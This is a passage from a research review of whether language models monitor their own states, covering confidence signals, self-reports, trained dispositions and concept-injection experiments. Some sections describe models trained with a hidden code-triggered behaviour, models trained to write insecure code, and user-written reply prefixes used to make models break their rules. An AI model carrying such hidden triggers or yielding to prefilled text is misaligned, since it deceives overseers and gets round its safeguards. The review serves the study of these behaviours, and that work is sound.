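This shows that the direction has a causal effect, but confidence here was defined as the gap between the model's best answer and the option to abstain, so widening that gap should reduce abstention almost by definition. In Crystal and Foote's terms, the push might only have strengthened the main responses relative to the uncertain one.

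### A strong answer or a judgement about the answer?

On a first-order reading, confidence is just the strength of the leading answer. The same signal selects the answer and determines the confidence, so a model declines to answer when every candidate is weak. This reading can explain calibration in base models, the link between confidence and consistency, and much of models' abstention. It also fits the main finding of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), since a model will tend to keep a strong answer whether or not it is true.

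If a first-order system always picks its strongest answer, and its confidence is only the strength of that answer, it has no basis for concluding that the answer is wrong. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) used this limitation as a test. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions, stated its confidence, and later judged whether its answers were correct. It accepted 98 percent of its right answers and rejected 32 percent of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, the original answer probabilities predicted which ones it would reject no better than chance (an AUC of 0.48), but its stated confidence predicted this fairly well (0.74).

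Stated confidence contains something besides the strength of the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways it could arise: the model could work out its confidence when asked, or do so automatically while answering and store the result. Kumaran and colleagues report evidence for storage. The model's activity at the line break just after the answer, before any request to check it, was a better predictor than its stated confidence of which errors it would later reject.

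They call this a second-order system, in which one process produces the answer and a partly independent process evaluates it. They compare it to failing to recall a name but recognising that a suggestion is wrong. This is a weaker idea than a second-order state. To judge whether "Lima" is the capital of Peru, a model needs to know about Peru, not who wrote "Lima". Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers it hadn't produced than at rejecting its own, perhaps because it found its own errors the most plausible. An ordinary ability to check facts could explain most of this.

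One result is harder to explain in that way. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the activity at the line break helped predict whether the new answer would be right (an AUC of 0.61), while its stated confidence and answer probabilities did not. The activity therefore carried information about what the model can do, not only about whether "Lima" fits the question. But the effect is small, and an outsider might also be able to guess which mistakes are easy to fix.

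How much of this counts as metacognition depends partly on whether monitoring requires a metarepresentation. Proust could count a model as metacognitive if it declines to answer because its attempt is going badly, whereas Carruthers, like Singh and colleagues, would want the model to represent its answer as uncertain.

There is less evidence for passive learners than this range of experiments suggests. Nakkiran and colleagues showed that base models have calibrated answers and that some can easily learn to forecast their own answers. The base models that Yax and colleagues tested predicted their accuracy well after being trained on their own results. The models that delegated, abstained or rejected their own mistakes had all been post-trained, so we can't tell whether training on prediction alone would have led them to use confidence in these ways.

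## Can a system's reports about itself be more than repetition of what it has read?

Researchers can measure calibration and abstention without asking a model to describe itself. Self-descriptions are harder to interpret, because people have written a great deal about doubting, remembering and making up their minds. A model that learns to predict this writing will describe thinking whether or not it monitors anything.

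LaMDA, a chatbot from Google, wrote that it was aware of its existence and felt "happy or sad at times". The philosopher David Chalmers mentions an obvious problem with this report in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), which is that LaMDA had learned from an enormous amount of text in which people talk about consciousness.

### People repeat common explanations too

Human self-descriptions raise the same problem. In their 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent preferred the pair on the far right, and 12 percent preferred the pair on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason. When the experimenters asked whether position could have made a difference, nearly all the shoppers said no.

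Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a common theory of why anyone would behave that way. People commonly believe that shoppers choose stockings for their quality, so a stranger could have explained the shopper's choice in the same way she did.

People's reports about their own choices can be more accurate than this. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people chose between options with several features and stated how much each feature mattered to them. In the best result so far, these statements correlated at about 0.80 with how much the features had influenced the choices. The shopper who is wrong about why she chose the stockings may also be right that she can't remember where she parked. The same speaker can repeat familiar explanations in some reports and monitor their own state in others, so one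 invented explanation, such as Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud, doesn't tell us where a model's other reports come from.

### Keeping the descriptions out of the training data

The most direct way to prevent repetition is to train a system on text that doesn't describe minds. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the physicist Edwin Turner proposed a test of this kind for machine consciousness. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) explains that developers would cut a highly capable system off from the internet and from most information about consciousness, then question it through a chat terminal. One question is "Could you survive the permanent deletion of your program?" Others might involve people who swap bodies, as in the film *Freaky Friday*.

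Even young children follow such films easily, supposedly because they are familiar with their own experience. If a system could discuss these ideas without having read about them, the best explanation might be that it was also drawing on its own experience. Failure would be only weak evidence that it lacked experience, since human infants would also fail.

The same method could work for metacognition. Developers could remove all talk of doubting, guessing and forgetting, then see whether the model still found a way to express that it didn't know something. There are several difficulties:

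- The system must know enough to understand the questions but not enough to fake the answers. Udell and Schwitzgebel say that it should be able to discuss a film about people who swap jobs and, unless it is conscious, get conspicuously lost when the characters swap bodies. It isn't clear how much knowledge would be too much for a system that is good at filling gaps.
- Removing the explicit words may not be enough. A story in which a man goes back to check that he locked the door contains a lot of information about doubt, even if the word never appears. A sceptic could always say that some trace of this kind had survived, and each attempt to remove more would mean training another large model from scratch.
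- Udell and Schwitzgebel's main objection is what they call the audience problem. The test is meant for people who worry that a system could behave as if it were conscious without having the right internal structure. These people should have the same worry about a system that passes.
- If Heyes and colleagues are right that people learn from others how to sort and name their inner signals, removing the talk may remove something that a learner needs. A model could then fail although it had signals to report.

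The audience problem is less serious for metacognition than for consciousness, because monitoring is partly a matter of what a signal tracks and how the system uses it, and researchers can check both.

Chalmers asked in 2023 whether anyone could build a language model that described consciousness without having learned from similar descriptions. According to FQxI's *Susan Schneider's Artificial Consciousness Test Featured in Vox*, Schneider suggests testing a model that has learned only from a small, curated set of texts, before it encounters the wider internet. Nobody seems to have published a full trial. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) comes closest, with an experiment on WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia. But Wikipedia has long articles on consciousness and memory, and WikiBERT can't respond to prompts or write new text, so it could hardly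 pass or fail Schneider's test.

It is easier to leave the training data alone and ask a model about something that people never describe in themselves, such as processing text in tokens. In *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, Shiller discusses a 2024 study by Rudolf Laine and colleagues, in which models were bad at counting the tokens in strings of 3 to 20 tokens. Shiller once thought this was damning, because if models can't report how many steps they took to read a phrase, it is hard to believe they can report anything subtler. He now thinks counting tokens would take quite sophisticated introspection, because a model's later processing gets information about earlier tokens as weighted averages, which are badly suited to counting, and mostly draws on the last token of each word.

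### Comparing a model with an outsider

Another approach is to compare a model's predictions about itself with those of an outsider that has the same information, as Xiao and colleagues did for confidence.

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical questions. For instance, a model might be given a list of countries and asked for the second letter of the one it would add next. The researchers trained two models on the same facts about the first model's answers. The first model still predicted its own answers better than the second model did. When the researchers changed the first model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed as well.

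Nobody has written down which country a particular model would add to a particular list, so the model can't have been repeating text about itself. But Binder and colleagues acknowledge that it could have used self-simulation, silently working out that it would answer "Lithuania" and then reporting the letter "i". This gives the model an advantage over an outsider, who has to guess the country. But the model only has to answer the original question and spell the result, which takes no concept of itself or of having answers.

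Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise a further objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. One model may predict another badly just because the two differ in their training data and in how they learn from it. Your identical twin could probably predict your answers better than a stranger could, without any access to your mind. So a model's predictions about itself should be compared with a near twin's predictions about it.

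They made this comparison with grammar. Given a pair of sentences s₁ and s₂ that differ in one feature, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", a model's underlying preference is

D = log P(s₁) − log P(s₂)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and calculated from the probabilities of its possible replies how strongly it favoured s₁. Call this stated preference M. For every pair of models A and B, they then measured how well A's stated preferences correlated with B's underlying ones. In simplified form, they fitted

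r(M_A, D_B) = a + b × similarity(A, B) + c × same(A, B)

where "same" is 1 if A and B are one model and 0 otherwise. If models have special access to their own preferences, c should be positive. If a model predicts itself well only because nothing else resembles it as much, b should be positive and c should be zero.

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. They analysed 294 sentence pairs, leaving out those on which almost all the models agreed. The models were good at picking the grammatical sentence by either method, so they could evidently handle the questions. But the correlation between a model's stated preferences and any model's underlying preferences, including its own, never exceeded 0.25. A model's stated preferences matched the underlying preferences of a copy trained from a different random starting point about as well as they matched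 its own. After the researchers controlled for similarity between models, the match with its own preferences was, if anything, slightly weaker than expected. The results were the same when models chose between two possible next words, whether in news stories, Wikipedia articles, nonsense sentences or random strings of words.

Several of these were base models, so the result is directly relevant to passive learners. It is also compatible with the small private signal that Ashuach and colleagues found with probes, since a model can have that signal without using it in its statements.

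One weakness is that the questions were about English, not about the model. A model with perfect access to its own probabilities might still not use them when asked which sentence is grammatical, just as an editor who often splits infinitives might mark one as an error. The experiment shows that models' judgements about language don't draw specially on their own probabilities. It doesn't show what they would do if asked which sentence they were more likely to write.

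### Changing a disposition and asking about it

Researchers can also train a model to have a disposition that no text attributes to it, then check whether its self-description changes to match. For *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 500 questions that offered choices such as a guaranteed $50 or a 50 percent chance of winning $100. They trained one copy of GPT-4o to always take the riskier option and another to always take the safer one. The training examples didn't contain words such as "risk".

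They then asked each copy to describe its attitude to risk in one word. The first answered "bold" 54 percent of the time and otherwise nearly always "aggressive" or "reckless". The second always answered "cautious". Ordinary GPT-4o gave a wider range of answers, most often "balanced". The researchers also told the copies that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse ones in French, then asked a question about photosynthesis, and the copies again responded differently.

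A harder version used a game in which one player tries to make the other say a secret word without mentioning it. After training on dialogues from this game, models scored above 0.9 when they had to pick out their word from a list of 100. They could also describe the word. If it was "bark", a model might answer that the goal was to make the user name the outer layer of a tree.

The risk experiment also worked with Llama-3.1-70B, whose new training was strictly passive. GPT-4o wrote the questions, the researchers fixed the answers, and nothing Llama produced affected either. So a model can acquire a new and accurate self-description without learning from the results of its own choices. However, Llama had already been through post-training, which may be how it learned to describe itself at all.

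Repetition could still play a part. Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may already link how people behave with how they describe themselves. People who take gambles often call themselves bold, so a model that learns to gamble might also learn to call itself bold.

Plunkett and colleagues made this much less likely by using random preferences. They invented 100 characters who each faced one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. The options always differed in the same five features, for example floor area and ceiling height. Each feature had a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher score

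S = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

where oᵢ is the option's value on feature i. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, but never showed them the weights.

After this training, the weights that best explained the models' new choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a choice and report only how heavily they were weighing each feature. These reports correlated with the weights in the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from models without the training correlated with these weights at 0.10 and −0.01.

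A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters, which raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. Correlations also rose for new characters whose preferences the models had not been taught, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

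Common sense can't explain the first of these results, because the weights were random. The models also couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading their earlier choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation. Still, Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. They accept that training on the choices may also have given the models a tendency to report the right weights without introspection.

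### Predicting labels made from a model's own activity

Dispositions are a roundabout way to study internal states, since researchers infer them from choices. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, used the activity itself. They gave models first-person sentences about right and wrong behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her or hates her. They averaged the network's activity over each sentence x to get h(x), then gave the sentence a label:

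y = 1 if w · h(x) > t, and otherwise y = 0

Li and colleagues showed the model a series of labelled sentences and had it predict the label of a new one. Each label depended on whether the model's own activity, measured along a direction w in the space of possible activity, passed a cut-off t. They therefore took success as evidence that the model was monitoring that activity.

The models improved as they saw more examples. They did best on the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. They did fairly well on directions along which their activity varied a lot, and worse on those along which it varied little. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and report only a small part of what happens inside them.

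Singh and colleagues found that the models could have succeeded without monitoring anything. The label for the moral direction mostly depends on whether the behaviour was wrong, which any reader can judge. They removed this clue by shuffling the moral labels before calculating the direction. The new direction still measured the model's activity but had no meaning. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

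For the directions of greatest variation, simple classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. These classifiers received only the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words before any layer of the network has processed them.

They got a similar result for an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that experiment, a model that knew the capital of France was Paris received evidence that it was Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the network represented each answer, sorted the measurements into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class. Singh and colleagues compared the models' published accuracy with that of a classifier given only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome":

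| Share of labels predicted correctly | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier given two names | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The classifier was given neither the conflicting evidence nor any sign of a conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect it relied on something simple, such as how common the names are. The differences for Llama are small, but the classifier only had to match the model to show that the task didn't require access to internal states.

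A network computes its activity from the text, so an outsider with a full copy of the network could always work out the label. This qualifies the criticism, but Singh and colleagues' classifiers are still convincing because they were so simple.

The shuffled labels are also a harsh test. People can report that they are in pain, but they couldn't report the activity of an arbitrary mixture of their neurons. A model might likewise monitor only meaningful states. So the drop in accuracy shows that the original success is poor evidence of monitoring, but it doesn't show that models monitor nothing. A better test would use a state that is meaningful to the model and that a reader can't easily infer from the text.

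### One stored fact behind both the behaviour and the description

Shiller proposes that accurate self-descriptions have a common cause with the behaviour they describe. Suppose a base model continues two separate texts. In one, an interviewer asks Spider-Man whether self-indulgence or justice is the more important virtue. In the other, the Green Goblin suggests to Spider-Man that they rule the town together. The model will probably have Spider-Man praise justice and turn the Goblin down. What Spider-Man says about himself matches what he does because the model uses the same knowledge of Spider-Man for both, without having to examine his mind or its own.

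The assistant may be a character that the model portrays. If training on gambles adds "likes risks" to the model's stored picture of the assistant, the model will have the assistant choose gambles and call itself bold. Shiller argues that this can happen even though the model never read a description of the assistant as a risk-taker, because training changes whatever the model's choices were based on. If we trained a model on examples of Spider-Man professing criminal intentions, we would expect it to predict a villainous Spider-Man in comic books and Reddit threads too.

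Some of Betley and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. After learning to gamble, their models also tended to describe "my friend Lucy" as risk-seeking, though less strongly than they described themselves that way. Inspecting its own preferences would give a model no reason to say this about Lucy, but a stored fact such as "everyone likes risks" would. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers added examples of other people choosing normally.

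In another experiment, the models learned one secret word for the assistant and another for a character called Quanta-Lingua. The researchers asked who was more likely to steer a conversation towards a certain word, and offered a misleading name as the alternative, such as "RingBot" for the word "ring". The models gave Quanta-Lingua a probability of 0.40 when that was the right answer, but gave "you" only 0.18 when that was right. If the models had special access to their own dispositions, the question about themselves should have been easier. Betley and colleagues suggest that the models had preconceptions about themselves. We would expect this if "you" is one more character the model has learned about.

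Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, provide evidence that adding a single fixed vector to a model's internal activity can change both its behaviour and its description of itself. They found a vector that made a model more likely to choose gambles. The model then described itself as a risk-taker in every test, as did a model trained on gambles. A similar vector for writing insecure code produced matching self-descriptions 87 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent after ordinary training.

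The two vectors were almost unrelated, and each had little effect on self-descriptions in the other's domain. Bozoukov and colleagues take this as a sign that models adopt separate personas for different contexts and have no unified self-awareness. Their interpretation would count against self-referential abstraction, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because "takes risks" and "writes insecure code" are different facts. We would expect them to have different vectors even if one general ability allowed the model to report both.

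The common-cause explanation also works for Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, where the reports were, strictly speaking, about characters such as Macbeth. A model that has learned how much Macbeth dislikes high ceilings can use that knowledge both to choose his flat and to say what matters to him. The explanation also helps explain why models describe some of their behaviour so badly. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no facts about itself that described the mechanisms it used to add 36 and 59, so its description had to come from elsewhere, presumably from how people explain addition.

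Other results are harder to explain this way. A model is unlikely to store the second letter of every country it might name, so explaining Binder and colleagues' results also requires self-simulation.

Betley and colleagues also trained models whose secret word depended on a code in the user's message. The word was "bark" if the code began with 392 and "ring" if it began with 718. These models gave a probability of 0.95 to the statement that their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the message. Models trained on the same material, but with no link between codes and words, gave it 0.75. The two rules are enough to produce the behaviour, and neither includes the fact that the behaviour is conditional, so the network must have represented this fact as well, or at least some trace of it. The result is less impressive because the comparison models' figure was also high, and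 the models trained with the link couldn't report which code went with which word.

Finally, a stored fact about the assistant's character can't show whether its latest answer is wrong. The common cause therefore doesn't explain the signals that Kumaran and colleagues found, which varied from one answer to the next. It explains only a system's knowledge of what it is generally like, which is the basis of what Proust calls concept-based monitoring.

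### What a decisive test would have to exclude

A decisive test would need a state that no text describes and no reader could guess. Random weights like those in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment would work if they belonged to the model itself rather than to a character such as Macbeth. The model would have to report them in a new conversation, so that it couldn't infer them from its earlier choices.

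The test would also need to give an outside model a fair chance to describe the system. Researchers could take two copies of one model, give each copy different random weights, and train both on as many examples of the other's choices as of their own. If each copy then described its own weights better than the other copy's, neither similarity nor extra evidence could explain the difference. A simple classifier that saw only the questions should fail completely.

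This would still not exclude a common cause, because each copy might have a better stored description of "you" than of its twin. To exclude it, researchers would have to change what a copy does without changing what it has stored about itself. Suppose the copy has learned to give ceiling height a weight of 60. The researchers could alter its network at a point in the computation after any stored description has had its effect, so that height has a weight of 20 in its choices. If the copy still reports 60, it is relying on the stored description. If it reports 20, the report depends on how the copy now chooses.

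Even then, the model might have silently worked through several imaginary choices and inferred the weight from the results, as an outsider could by watching it choose. Its answer would be the same either way. Singh and colleagues therefore want evidence about the network's internal organisation as well as its reports. Researchers would have to trace which computation produced the "20" and show that it represented the weighting itself and not only the flats.

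## Can language models detect changes made inside them?

In concept injection, researchers test a model's self-monitoring by altering its internal activity on some trials and not others. The main advantage of this test is that nothing in the model's training text could show which trials were altered. If the model reports the difference accurately, neither repeated text nor a stored fact about the assistant's character can explain its success.

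### How concept injection works

Suppose the concept is bread. Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activity in one layer of the network, at the last position before its reply. He did the same for many other words and subtracted their average:

v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

Here h is the recorded activity. Much of it has nothing to do with bread, since every request of this form calls for an explanation of something. The subtraction removes what the requests have in common and leaves v. Adding enough of v to the model's activity in an ordinary conversation makes the model bring up bread, which is evidence that v roughly represents bread.

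The test takes place in a new conversation. The prompt explains that half of the trials will include an artificial "thought", which a researcher adds to the model's network. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On an injection trial, the software changes the activity in the chosen layer from just before the question to the end of the reply:

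h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. On a control trial it is zero.

When the model chooses the first word of its reply, the preceding text is the same on trials with and without an injection. If "yes" is more likely on injection trials, the difference must come from inside the network. This argument no longer holds once the injected word appears in the reply. In one trial, the model denied noticing anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then reported a thought about amphitheaters. Anyone could have drawn that conclusion from the text alone. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently.

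Detecting an injection is more interesting than naming the injected concept, because a model with extra "bread" activity tends to say "bread" whatever the question. The bread pattern has no obvious connection with the word "yes", so the network has to process the disturbance further to correctly answer "yes" when asked whether a concept was injected.

### What the Claude models noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey used the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the models that Anthropic had released to the public claimed an injection in 100 control trials, though the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3 percent. So Opus 4.1 didn't get its successes by saying "yes" a lot.

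The model usually failed to notice weak injections, and very strong ones caused it to become absorbed in the concept. After an injection of "dust", for example, it described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. Sometimes an injection affected the model's wording even though it denied noticing one: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random patterns had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 out of 100.

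Lindsey told VentureBeat, in *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed*, that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", since training had never presented the model with this task. That is a fair defence of the low score, but it doesn't explain why a network never exposed to injections in training would develop a way to detect them. Lindsey supposes that the mechanism developed for some other purpose.

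Detection also depends a good deal on the prompt. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 percent. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept as something in its own processing.

In another test, the model read an unrelated sentence while Lindsey injected "bread" at the same positions. The model could often answer "bread" when asked what word it was thinking about, and could still copy the sentence exactly when asked to repeat it. All the models did both more often than chance, so the injection hadn't simply replaced the text they were reading. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, since networks keep different kinds of information about the same words and routinely retrieve whichever kind a task needs.

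He also tested whether models could control their internal activity. He asked them to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about aquariums. The internal pattern for aquariums was stronger when models were told to think about them, although it usually stayed above its normal level even when they were told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had much the same effect as the instruction. This is some control over internal activity, but it needn't involve any monitoring, since the same machinery that prepares a model to write about aquariums could produce it.

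### Recognising words that somebody else supplied

A user can write the beginning of a model's reply and have the model continue from there. Some users do this to get a model to break its rules, so it is useful for a model to recognise words it didn't generate.

Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the model's answer himself. When he wrote "bread" after a sentence that had nothing to do with bread, the model typically said afterwards that the word was an accident. He then repeated the trial with the bread pattern injected while the model read the sentence, before the supplied word. The model was then more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread.

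Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the supplied answer, when Lindsey asked whether the model had meant it. The model seems to compare the supplied word with its own activity from before the word appeared. This resembles the comparison that von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed for movement, but with an expected word instead of an expected change in what an animal sees. The model's invented reasons are like those of the shoppers who said they chose stockings for their quality.

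Prediction training could plausibly give a model what it needs to detect changes made inside it. A surprising text is likely to remain surprising, so keeping track of how predictable the text has been so far helps the model predict what comes next. When the model writes the assistant's words, its earlier prediction is the closest thing it has to an intention.

Alternatively, the injected pattern may have made the sentence itself seem to be about bread. "Bread" would then be a natural response to it, and the model could accept the word without referring to any earlier intention. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because a network may use different information to copy words than to judge their topic.

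The effect was strongest when Lindsey injected the concept slightly over halfway through the network. The layer that worked best for detecting thoughts didn't work here, so the mechanism that lets the model disown a word is probably separate from the one that lets it report an injection.

### A default "No" and what switches it off

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, investigated how models detect injected thoughts. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model whose internal activity outsiders can examine, and tested it on 500 concepts. Detection varied widely by concept. At the setting they used most, the model detected "trees" on 97 percent of trials and "monuments" on none.

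They broke the activity in each layer down into features, which are components that respond to particular kinds of text or situation. Two groups of features mattered. The first group, called evidence carriers, lies mostly in the layers immediately after the injection. Each evidence carrier responds more strongly as the activity moves further in a direction specific to that feature. Some are specific, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite", while others respond to interjections and abrupt transitions in informal writing. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and no small group of them is essential.

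The second group, the gates, lies in later layers. Gates push the model towards answering "No", and they are most active when nobody has injected anything. Evidence carriers suppress them. In simplified form, the activity of a gate is

g = b − (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

where b is its normal level and each e is the suppression from one evidence carrier. As long as g stays high, the model denies that it detects anything. When enough evidence accumulates, g falls, the default answer loses its support, and the model can say "yes".

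To test this account, Macar and colleagues changed the features directly. When they reset the most important gates during injections to the levels they would have had without one, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they set the gates to their injection-trial levels with nothing injected, the model reported an injection up to 25.1 percent of the time. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. The features that pushed most strongly towards "yes" had no real effect on detection. The model detects an injection when the evidence suppresses the gates that otherwise make it answer "No". It may miss so many injections because, for concepts like "monuments", the evidence doesn't suppress the gates enough.

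Naming the injected concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers. To test naming separately, the researchers started the model's reply with a sentence saying that it had detected a thought about something, and let the model fill in the concept. Resetting the gates, which removed most of the detection, reduced correct naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. So a model can have enough information to name an injected concept while denying that there is one, and it can also report an injection but name the wrong concept.

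Models seem to default to "No" more strongly than they need to. Post-training teaches them to refuse certain requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that it also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activity, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. They also trained a single fixed pattern that, when added to the network, raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts left out of the training, with no false alarms.

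This is better evidence than a hit rate because it shows how the disturbance leads to the answer, but it doesn't show that the network represents the disturbance as its own. Each evidence carrier responds to some direction of activity, and the gates add up the results. The circuit roughly resembles the response-strength model from the animal research, in which a monkey declines a trial when its tendency to give any answer is weaker than a constant tendency to choose the question mark. Here the model denies an injection unless the evidence outweighs a fairly constant tendency to answer "No".

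### A signal that the final answer conceals

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection was still running while the model answered. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model could detect an injection that had already ended. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They fixed the wording of a conversation's first exchange in advance, injected a concept while the model processed that exchange, and stopped the injection before asking about it. The only traces left were in the activity that a transformer stores for earlier text and uses when processing later text.

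The model almost always denied detecting an injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer can retrieve its earlier internal states and summarised Lindsey's findings. With this document, the probability of "yes" rose to 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one.

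Researchers can convert the activity in an intermediate layer to word probabilities as if it were the last layer, a technique called the logit lens. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent at around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't establish what suppresses the signal. Something like the gates in Gemma might be responsible, but the researchers haven't checked whether Qwen contains the same circuit.

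Traces of the particular concept survived as well. The researchers injected one of nine concepts and had the model choose from a numbered list, in a new order each time. They measured success in bits of mutual information. Identifying every concept perfectly would yield

log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits

and guessing would yield none. The document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best of the 24 prompts that they tried gave 1.66. Even with that prompt the results were patchy. The model identified "programming" almost every time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

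The results with other prompts don't support the idea that accurate information helped the model to introspect. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked about as well with no document. It worked best with meaningless filler text of the same length, which brought accuracy to 84 percent. (Accuracy here is the average of the success rates with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50 percent.) Telling the model, falsely, that the researchers had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document even lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, worse than guessing. The right wording can evidently bring out a signal that would otherwise not appear in the model's answers, even if the wording teaches the model nothing about itself.

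### Does injection just make "yes" more likely?

A disturbed network may become less sure of everything. If the normal answer is an almost certain "no", any loss of certainty makes "yes" more likely, which an experimenter could mistake for detection. *Introspection or entropy?* checks whether injection has the same effect on unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models don't meet the conditions for introspection. Macar and colleagues describe a similar finding by Victor Godet in a Mistral model, where injection shifted the answer to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" about as much as the answer to the question about injected thoughts.

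Evidence from Claude counts against this explanation. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and it didn't say "yes" any more often. The model's reports of injections also don't seem to be just a way to bring up the injected concept, such as bread. When Lindsey told it that it could name any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18 percent of trials.

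Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got a more mixed result. Injection barely affected answers to questions with obvious answers, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. But it shifted answers by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Answers to the question about injection shifted by up to 39.1 points, but with several of the prompts they shifted less than answers to the questions the model often gets wrong. Some of the effect in Qwen is therefore probably a general loss of certainty.

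Macar and colleagues have a neater argument against a simple push towards "yes". Suppose the model says "yes" whenever the injected pattern v points far enough in some particular direction w, which means that w · v exceeds a positive threshold. Reversing the pattern changes the sign:

w · (−v) = −(w · v)

so a pattern and its reverse can't both exceed the threshold. The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected fairly often, such as A and B, and injected the difference between them in each direction, A minus B and B minus A. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3 percent of the pairs. A single "yes" direction can't explain this, although it may contribute.

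Another way to prevent a general tendency to say "yes" from affecting the results is to ask the model where the change was made. A commenter on *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Larger models were more accurate, and the commenter argued that success must involve real access to internal states. Success does require the model to use information about where the disturbance was. But a sentence injected with the concept of bread, for example, might just stand out from the others, much as a misprinted word would, without the model treating the oddity as a fact about its own processing.

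### Injected thoughts and strange prompts

On every trial in Lindsey's main experiment, the model's internal state was either normal or had been altered, so a model that could only detect that something was unusual would score the same as one that could recognise interference with its activity. To separate these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". They left the network alone and used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

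Models first chose between the original two options, reporting an injected thought or reporting none. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the pattern seen in Claude, with few false alarms on ordinary control trials. If the test measured introspection, Llama's detection rate would make it much better at introspection than Claude Opus 4.1. But both models often reported an injected thought on gaslight trials.

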